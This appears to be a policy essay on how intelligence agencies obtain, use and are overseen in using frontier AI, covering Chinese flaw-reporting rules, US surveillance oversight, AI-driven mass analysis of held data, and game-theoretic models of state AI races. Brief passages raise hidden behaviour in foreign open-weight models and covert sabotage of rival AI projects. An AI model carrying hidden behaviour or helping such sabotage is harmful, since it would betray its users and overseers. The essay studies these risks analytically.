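Lawyers disagree about what Chinese law requires of companies. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued in an opinion for Huawei that the law did not let the government order the telecommunications company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that this missed the point because a Chinese company has no realistic way to resist in court. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreigners exaggerate what Article 7 requires, but also that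 the article matters little because the state has many other ways to pressure a company.

Clarke and Daum are probably right that the wording is not decisive. American and British law also force companies to help in secret. The practical difference is that Yahoo and Apple could challenge their orders before judges, and the unidentified company of 2022 won, while no Chinese company is publicly known to have done so.

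Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software or network equipment sold there to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Outside researchers are encouraged but not required to report flaws, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found Log4Shell, a very dangerous flaw in widely used software, and told the volunteers who maintained the software before telling the ministry.

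A flaw usually takes longer than 48 hours to fix, so the state learns of many while attackers can still exploit them. A 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reports reach organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule probably helped explain Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days. The sharing is well documented, but hackers' use of the reports is a plausible inference.

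AI could make the rule much more valuable to China. When an American AI developer privately reports a flaw its model found to the software's maker, the maker may have to tell Beijing within two days if it sells the product in China. Nobody has published how many foreign companies comply. If many do, the Chinese state may have learned of some of the thousands of flaws Mythos found before users received a fix. Companies can reduce this risk by preparing and releasing fixes quickly.

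Some ties between Chinese security bodies and AI companies are better documented than others. In 2017, Human Rights Watch used police purchasing records to show that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, supplied voice-identification systems to police. In 2025, Reuters found military purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The notices show that the armed forces wanted the models, but they don't prove that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download the models.

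The claim that DeepSeek willingly supports Chinese military and intelligence operations comes from an unnamed American official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025. American agencies have accused Chinese developers on the record of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, but these agencies represent a rival government. None of this establishes that the Ministry of State Security gets models before the public does, although it very likely could if it asked.

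Chinese developers must pass a security assessment run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials question the models partly to check their political answers. The public can read the rules for this testing, but not most of the results.

### Australia, Canada and other partners

Australia's 2018 Assistance and Access Act lets the attorney-general order a communications company to build a new ability to help investigators. The Act bars orders that would create a "systemic weakness" affecting other users, a limit that critics think is too vague. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA, can only request help under this law. Canada's agency, the Communications Security Establishment, may not direct its activities at Canadians. In June 2025 the Canadian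 government proposed requiring electronic service providers to be able to give authorities access to data, which would have brought Canada's law closer to Britain's.

These powers concern communications, and Australia and Canada buy most of their advanced AI and cloud services from American companies. In 2024 Australia chose Amazon to build a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. The data centres will be in Australia, which gives the agencies more protection against cut cables and foreign courts than against an American export order on the models they run there. Canada has its own developer, Cohere, but Cohere's models are not at the frontier.

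The most visible cooperation is in published advice. In November 2023 agencies from 18 countries endorsed British and American guidelines for building AI systems securely. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center published guidance on running AI systems, written with its American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners. It advises organisations to keep model weights in isolated storage. The guidance is useful, but it doesn't bind companies or give the allies a right to examine models.

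The American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 covered every foreign national, with no public exception for the Five Eyes. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from China's Fudan University, predicted that the United States would sort countries into tiers and require the inner circle to accept American security standards. The paper overstates how settled American policy is, since officials soon lifted these restrictions and later reversed the request about British testing. But even Britain's place in the inner circle depended on American decisions.

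### What a state without a frontier developer can do

A government has more power over a technology company that stores data in its country than over one that only has users there, but neither lets it force a developer to hand over an AI model. Britain can order Apple to preserve access to British users' backups, and the Netherlands could regulate the data centre where Unit 8200 kept its recordings, but neither country could make Anthropic share its Mythos model.

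Britain has got further with developers through technical skill than through legal force. Developers let the institute test their models partly because its findings are useful to them, and other governments value its work too. In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Together these countries would be a larger market, harder for an American developer to ignore than any one of them, and they could all make access for testers a condition of sale.

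Open-weight models give an agency the best protection against losing access, because no foreign government can withdraw a copy the agency already has. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An agency could accept that delay for translation or searching its own files. The delay is more serious for defence, since an attacker may already have the newer model. Both models are also Chinese, so a Western agency would have to worry about hidden behaviour that nobody knows how to rule out.

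A country can also pay for a domestic alternative, as France did when its armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral. That costs more and probably gives worse results than buying the best American model. It makes the most sense for work in which an agency could not tolerate a six-week interruption.

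## Who oversees agencies that use frontier AI, and what escapes oversight?

American agencies have the best access to frontier models, so American overseers matter most. The American oversight system dates largely from 1975 and 1976, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. Besides SHAMROCK, the Church Committee described a CIA programme that opened Americans' mail and an FBI campaign to discredit Martin Luther King. Congress had known little about these activities and had not tried hard to find out.

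### The overseers and what they can stop

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress established the surveillance court in 1978 and later strengthened the inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies. After the attacks of September 2001, it created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to examine counterterrorism programmes.

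| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Secret budgets, briefings and programme files | Funding and legal powers, but rarely a single operation | Working, but split by party on surveillance |
| Surveillance court | The government's requests, its rules for handling data, and the violations it reports | Surveillance that needs the court's approval | Working, but officials missed the deadline for releasing a major opinion |
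| Inspectors general | Most of their own agency's files and staff | Nothing directly, since they investigate and recommend | Less secure since the dismissals of January 2025 |
| PCLOB | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Nothing directly, since it advises and publishes | One member out of five |

Much of the NSA's work abroad never reaches the court. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs it instead. The order requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they handle information about Americans, but a president can change the order without Congress's approval. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 6 June 2026, a few days before Section 702 lapsed, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. They chair the Senate's intelligence and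 judiciary committees, which are among the main overseers of surveillance law.

Among the overseers, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has lost the most capacity. In early 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members to conduct oversight business. Its staff still published a report in April 2026, praising Section 702 and warning that too few searches for Americans' information could mean missed threats. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Travis LeBlanc, another dismissed member, told Just Security that Europeans were worried too, because the agreement that lets companies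 send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general can still investigate how an agency uses AI, but they have more reason to worry about the consequences.

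The Senate Intelligence Committee is fully staffed and closely divided. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that in May 2026 the committee rejected two amendments by Senator Ron Wyden by nine votes to eight, with every Republican opposed. One concerned whistleblowers, and the other would have stopped intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. The majority does limit agencies it distrusts. The same bill would forbid the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to collect information on Americans. Senator Tom Cotton and four Republican colleagues presented that ban as a response to abuses under President Biden.

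### The telephone-records programme

The best-documented modern failure of this system lasted from 2006 to 2013. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly argued that all Americans' call records were relevant, because some would prove useful and nobody could know in advance which ones. The surveillance court accepted this in 2006 and renewed its orders about every 90 days. Telephone companies then gave the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, though not what people said.

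An analyst needed reasonable suspicion to look up a number, but could then follow its connections for three steps. If everybody called 100 different people, three steps would cover about a million numbers. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had also been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the reasonable-suspicion standard. For several months the judge made the agency seek approval for each search, but allowed the programme to continue.

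Some legislators knew about the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act but could not explain it to the public. In a September 2011 letter that PolitiFact reprinted, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned the Attorney General that the public was being misled about the legal authority for domestic surveillance. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting it. Three months later Snowden's documents revealed the data collection.

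The PCLOB then had its greatest success. In January 2014 a majority of its five members concluded that the law did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. This finding was hard to dismiss because the members had read the classified files. An appeals court rejected the government's interpretation of the law in May 2015. Congress voted to end bulk collection the next month, and the NSA stopped in November. Under the replacement programme, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested a narrower set with the court's approval. The NSA abandoned this programme in 2019. The board later found that it had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

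Overseers could see this programme for seven years, but it took a leak to end it. Once the public knew, oversight worked fairly well, mainly because an independent board could examine secret evidence and publish its judgement. The board now lacks the quorum to do the same for an AI programme.

In a letter, Senator Wyden (2026) urged his colleagues to read a classified account of a secret opinion by the surveillance court. Unnamed sources told Mother Jones that his warnings concerned a different opinion from the March 2026 ruling on search tools, which several journalists had assumed he meant (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the magazine that Wyden's earlier warnings about secret legal interpretations had proved right. That is a reason to take him seriously, though outsiders cannot tell what the other opinion permits.

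### What a model can do with data an agency already holds

Surveillance rules mostly control how an agency gets data and when an analyst may search it for a particular American. They do much less to restrict how much an agency may analyse, because for a long time the number of analysts limited that.

AI makes it much cheaper for an agency to read the messages it lawfully holds. Suppose an agency has a year of messages from 10,000 people, each of whom sends or receives 20 a day, and an average message is 50 tokens long. Each person's file is then 365,000 tokens, or about 274,000 words. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need about 18 hours per file, which costs about $900 at $50 an hour, roughly what a mid-level federal employee in Washington earns. Mythos 5 could read the same file for about $3.65 at Nesov's price of $10 per million tokens. For all 10,000 files, the rough totals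 are $9 million for analysts and $36,500 for the model.

| | One person's messages | 10,000 people's messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts** | 18 hours, about $900 | 182,500 hours, about $9 million |
| **Model** | $3.65 | $36,500 |

An agency would do this with human analysts only for something important, because it would occupy about 100 of them for a year. Using the model costs less than half of one analyst's salary, but the model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 10,000 people as suspicious, the agency might use the same model to check those 100.

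The surveillance court described a simpler version of this problem in a March 2025 opinion. In 2024 Congress required FBI agents to record their reasons for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans, and to get approval first. That August, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents narrow the data without following these rules. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, nobody counted or tracked the searches of Americans' information that agents made with it.

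A year later the court raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to an unnamed person cited in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The court still approved the programme for another year.

The 702 statute defined a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. Typing in an American's email address clearly fits that definition, but asking a model to read a whole collection and list everyone who seems angry about a trade deal may not. The government could argue that the analyst has not searched for any American, even if the answer is a list of Americans. Nothing public shows that an agency has made this argument about a language model, but the filtering tools raised much the same question.

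The agencies may soon do more analysis of this kind. Section 501 of the Senate's intelligence bill would let the NSA's director "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security, a broader role than producing reports from intercepted signals.

### Data that agencies buy

Even fewer of the rules apply to purchased data, because no court approves a purchase. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a telephone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to commercially sold location data. The NSA has taken a similar approach to the internet records it buys.

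Brokers also sell many other kinds of data. Biometric Update reports that airlines sold the government years of passenger records, which include destinations, contact details and payment details. A model could combine these with the location and browsing histories of everyone in a city. Each purchase might be lawful and fairly harmless, but the combined file would reveal more than the telephone records did.

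In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence adopted a policy that requires extra safeguards for sensitive purchased data. The executive branch wrote the policy and can withdraw it.

### Secret tests and companies that cannot speak

Nobody outside the government can check or contest the NSA's classified threshold for covered frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that officials could also widen or narrow the scope of their reviews without telling anyone.

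Public testing by CAISI might have made up for some of this. But in June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to two of the President's advisers, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, citing reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd 2026). Budd had voted against both of Wyden's amendments the month before, so he is not a habitual critic of the agencies. He argued that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". The letter set no deadline, and officials have no legal duty to answer a single senator.

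The halt seems a mistake. Some results should stay secret, such as instructions for making a model attack a power station. But a general finding that a model is easy to hijack helps its customers far more than it helps an attacker, who can find that out by trying.

Companies often know things that overseers do not, but may be unable to share them. Section 702 directives come with a duty of secrecy, and engineers who help an agency run a model sign secrecy agreements. Police demands cause a similar problem. Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal have asked for an investigation into vague, standard-form secrecy clauses in federal subpoenas, according to Jayapal's office. They say some of these clauses threaten companies with legal consequences for speaking. A cautious company will probably obey such a clause even if the clause has no legal force.

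The overseers also lack the means to examine AI for themselves. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. In September 2025 the PCLOB, which had by then lost Felten, had no AI tools covered by federal policy and no plans to get any, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An overseer who cannot run a model has to trust the agency's description of what the model does. If the agencies were short of chips on their classified networks in 2026, they were unlikely to have any to spare for inspectors.

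### What NSPM-11 removed

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, came with a public framework of rules for agencies that use AI. EPIC notes that the framework banned some uses, listed "high-impact" ones that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech, and they had to list their high-impact systems every year.

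Under these rules, the executive supervised itself, and most of the lists stayed secret. But an inspector general could compare an agency's conduct with a specific rule, and an employee could cite that rule when objecting to an order.

NSPM-11 revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 and made agency heads and commanders responsible for obeying the law and protecting privacy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance as one of several new restraints, but the ban does not restrict mass analysis of data that an agency lawfully holds. EPIC objects that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although permanent residents and other non-citizens in the United States also have constitutional rights.

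The new memorandum could still restore much of what NSM-25 required. Section 3(c) called for a policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September, including reporting requirements. Officials were to match it "to the extent appropriate" to the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. That wording also lets officials omit requirements they find inconvenient.

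NSPM-11's classified annex makes the change harder to judge. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but the White House (2024) gave an example of its subject, countering hostile uses of AI. NSPM-11 describes its annex only as addressing "sensitive national security issues". The annex might contain strict rules for the NSA, or exceptions to the public rules. The public cannot find out which, though the intelligence committees should be able to.

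### The agencies' case

Agencies have good reasons for much of this secrecy. A target who learns how the NSA reads his messages will change his habits, as Iran did after President Reagan revealed too much about Libyan messages in 1986. The NSA's hacking benchmark would also be much less useful if it were public.

Supporters can also point to controls that worked. The Justice Department's own overseers discovered the FBI's filtering tool. In 2011 the surveillance court ruled that the NSA was handling part of its upstream collection unconstitutionally, and the agency changed its procedures. A former chief judge of the court said in March 2026 that its judges frequently push back and make agencies modify their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). FBI searches for Americans under Section 702 fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518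 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

The true number for 2024 was probably higher than reported, because the FBI was using its uncounted filtering tool that year. The PCLOB's staff nevertheless suggested that the decline might mean agents had become too hesitant. Internal controls detect violations, but fixing them can take years. If the reports about the March 2026 ruling are right, the court was still objecting to filtering tools 19 months after officials found the first one.

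The agencies' argument for secrecy is also stronger for methods than for legal interpretations. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing whether American law counts an AI summary as a search. Yet the US government kept its reading of the Patriot Act, and the programme that depended on it, secret for seven years.

### Which remedies would help?

The most useful change would be a law that covers analysis. Congress could define a query to include asking a model to pick out, profile or summarise Americans, however the request is worded. It could also limit how many Americans' records an agency may analyse without a court order, so that agencies could not get round the rule by buying the data.

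Existing proposals cover only parts of this. Wyden's bill would require the government to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages collected under Section 702, except in emergencies, and before buying sensitive data about Americans. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives includes a ban on federal law enforcement buying personal data from brokers. A proposed amendment to the House defence bill (2026) would deny the Pentagon money for AI used in domestic surveillance "that would require a warrant", but it would not cover purchased data for as long as the government thinks buying it requires no warrant.

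A strict warrant rule can delay an agency that needs to check quickly whether hackers have broken into an American company. Emergency exceptions and the company's consent would cover many of these cases. Wyden wrote that in his time on the Intelligence Committee he had never heard a convincing security argument against the requirement. Most of his Republican colleagues on the committee evidently disagree.

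Audit logs are cheaper and should be less controversial. Software can save every request to a model and every answer, whereas nobody can record what an analyst thinks while reading a file. An inspector general could then search the log for requests about journalists or politicians, perhaps with another model's help. The FBI's filtering tool shows that this fails if even one tool is not logged. Agencies should therefore have to connect every tool to the log before using it, and the office being inspected should not be able to edit the log.

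Congress also needs people who can understand these logs. The Senate committee's report recommends faster security clearances, or one-time access to classified information, for leading AI companies and researchers, so that agencies can warn them about foreign threats. Congress could use the same methods to bring in engineers for its committees and the surveillance court. These engineers would need some computing power on a classified network and the right to test the agency's actual system. Many would come from AI companies and hope to return, so conflict-of-interest rules would matter.

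The committee's bill would require intelligence officials to report any "novel" use of AI before deploying it. This could be valuable, because overseers usually learn of a programme after agencies have come to depend on it. But the agencies would presumably decide what counts as novel, and might describe a model that reads a million people's messages as a faster version of an old search tool. A reporting requirement based on the number of people affected would be harder to avoid. The bill would also require the NSA's director to assess whether the process for disclosing software flaws works for AI, but someone else should review that assessment because the NSA runs the process's secretariat.

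Delayed publication would let outsiders contest a secret rule without exposing a current operation. The government already promises to review significant surveillance court opinions for release within 180 days. It released the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, according to ODNI (2025). Wyden accepted a 45-day extension of Section 702 in return for Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, requesting the release of the March 2026 opinion within 15 days, The Intercept (2026) reported. The administration did not release it and then missed the 180-day deadline on 13 September, as Baratta (2026) noted in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

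In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Congress was then debating whether to restore Section 702, but no public version of the court's latest criticism of it was available. Missing a deadline should have a consequence, such as suspending the disputed practice until the court's opinion is published.

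The delay before publishing AI test results could be fairly short. Year-old results reveal little about the newest models, so CAISI and the NSA could publish most of their findings after a year and withhold particular attacks that still work. By contrast, the Church Committee's archive became eligible for release only in October 2026, half a century after the committee finished its work, and it still has to go through a declassification review.

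Protected disclosure matters most when the other remedies fail. An intelligence employee with an urgent complaint needs instructions on how to contact the congressional committees securely before taking it to them, so an agency can block the complaint by never providing them. Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let the employee go ahead if no instructions arrived within seven days.

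Congress should give AI companies' staff the same protected way to report concerns. An engineer working inside the NSA probably counts as a contractor and already has some protection, but a colleague at the company's headquarters who receives a secret order to alter a model may have none. The law could let both of them tell a cleared inspector general or congressional committee, whatever their secrecy agreements say, while still forbidding them to tell the press. Company lawyers would then have a lawful way to report concerns, which the telegraph companies' lawyers lacked in 1945.

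## Do intelligence agencies make an AI race between states more dangerous?

In an AI race, intelligence agencies tell their governments how far ahead or behind a rival is, steal the rival's technology, and protect their own side's projects or sabotage the other side's. Surveillance laws mostly protect a country's own citizens and hardly limit what its agencies do to a rival's AI developers. Theft from the leader tends to make a race more dangerous, because a leader with a smaller lead has less time to be careful. The effect of information about a rival's progress is harder to predict. It can calm a government that wrongly thinks it is losing, or alarm one that thought it was safely ahead.

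### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

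A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The most safety the leader can afford follows from what the other team would do:

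1. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the laggard lets the leader win, the laggard can expect a value of *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It can then expect a value of about *s* − *D*.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being more than *D*/*e*.
4. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is at most *D*/*e*. The risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

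If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.5 without being overtaken, so the risk is 50 percent. At a safety level of 0.6, the laggard would expect a payoff of 0.24 from letting the leader win and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

If the laggard's spies stole enough to halve the lead to 0.15, the leader could maintain safety of only 0.25, and the risk would rise to 75 percent. Sabotage that set the leader back by 0.15 would have the same effect. If the theft also caused a scandal that raised enmity to 0.75, the risk would be 80 percent. An agency that prevented the theft would keep the risk at 50 percent.

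### When does knowing more help?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. Their model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 |
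|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to gamble. Real governments know something about their own projects, so comparing the last two rows is more useful. Spying on a rival raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so a bad outcome usually requires both to be weak. When each team also knows its rival's capability, a bad outcome can happen whenever the two are close in capability.

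Theft is less dangerous if the leader never finds out. The leader would not react, and the thief would become somewhat more careful, because a team that knows only its own capability takes more safety precautions the more capable it is.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the higher score usually wins but not always. How strongly a team's score affects its chance of winning is called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time. This rises to 65 percent at a decisiveness of 6 and 88 percent at 20.

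In the paper's main example, when decisiveness is below about 6, the race is safer if both teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that discover they are close have little to gain from reducing safety. Above that level, a small lead matters so much that close rivals give up most of their safety to get it.

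It is unclear which side of that line AI is on. Developers know that more computing power generally makes better models, which suggests high decisiveness. But the leading companies keep overtaking one another, which suggests that a small lead does little to decide the race. If AI starts to do most AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Accurate spying would then be most dangerous near the end of the race, when governments would also want it most.

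Several assumptions carry these results:

- **There is one winner.** If the second team's AI arrives a few months later and is nearly as useful, losing costs much less.
- **Safety always costs speed.** Some safety work also makes a model more reliable and so more useful, which would weaken the incentive to skip it.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness matter too, both teams invested less in safety and the risk rose.
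- **Teams cannot make agreements.** If they can, information also lets each check that the other is keeping its promise.

Whether a large lead is safe depends on the model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. They found that a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A laggard with no hope of winning safely may deploy the technology anyway.

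Some experimental evidence supports worrying about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. People playing a game have much less to lose than governments do, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The percentages from the models are not forecasts either.

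### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite. By September 1961 the photographs had led analysts to cut their estimates drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true count that year at 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

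They argue that America might not have built up so quickly if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength. This seems right for the years before 1961. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning the truth. Better intelligence removed the original reason for the programme, but by then it had contracts and political support.

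The wrong estimates also benefited some of the people who made them. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the missiles, estimated Soviet strength to be higher than the Army and Navy did. Similarly, an AI company that wants fewer rules or an agency that wants a larger budget benefits if China appears to be close behind.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. American scientists raced against a German project that never came close to building a weapon. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds.

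Other cases suggest that secrecy can be safer. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

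### Atomic espionage

On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Nagasaki bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, so American intelligence had missed both the theft of bomb secrets and its effect. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, although his main scientific advisers on atomic energy had opposed a crash programme. This fits the model fairly well, since the leading state cared more about speed once it knew its lead had shrunk.

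Signals intelligence did help to catch Fuchs, but only after the Soviet Union had what it needed from him. American code-breakers had been working on old Soviet cables in a project called Venona, and in 1949 the decrypted messages pointed to him.

One objection is that the theft may have made the world safer by ending the American monopoly sooner. The race model counts only accidents, not the danger that the winner might abuse its power. Someone who fears a single government with unmatched AI more than an accident might welcome a theft that gave a second government the same AI model. But theft is a poor way to balance power, because a stolen model can spread further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

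### Spying that makes agreements possible

Intelligence agencies also made nuclear arms control possible. The American and Soviet treaties of 1972 relied on "national technical means", a euphemism for satellites and listening posts. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide its weapons from it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 barred both sides from encrypting missile-test data that the other needed to check compliance, which made it easier for signals intelligence agencies to verify the treaty.

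The method worked best on large objects. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Biological weapons were much harder to check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly ran an enormous programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

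Satellites can find most large data centres, but they can't reveal the purpose of a training run or the discovery of a better algorithm. Agencies could therefore check compliance with a limit on the size of training sites more easily than with a ban on a particular kind of research.

Recent economic models support the case for agreements that let rivals see each other's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Drew Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for the gap between what a company has built and what it has released by assuming that others see its internal progress only after a delay. A promise to slow down is much less useful if a rival can break it for six months before anyone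 notices.

*The IAEA Solution* proposes a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. Both sides would need good intelligence to know whether the laggard had given up the technology.

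### Sabotage as deterrence

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining total dominance through superintelligence. Knowing this, states might decide not to seek such dominance. The sabotage could start with covert hacking, probably by signals intelligence agencies, and end with missile strikes on data centres.

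The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

The comparison with Iran's nuclear programme is not very encouraging. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly built by American and Israeli agencies, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. The hacking delayed Iran but did not settle the dispute, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

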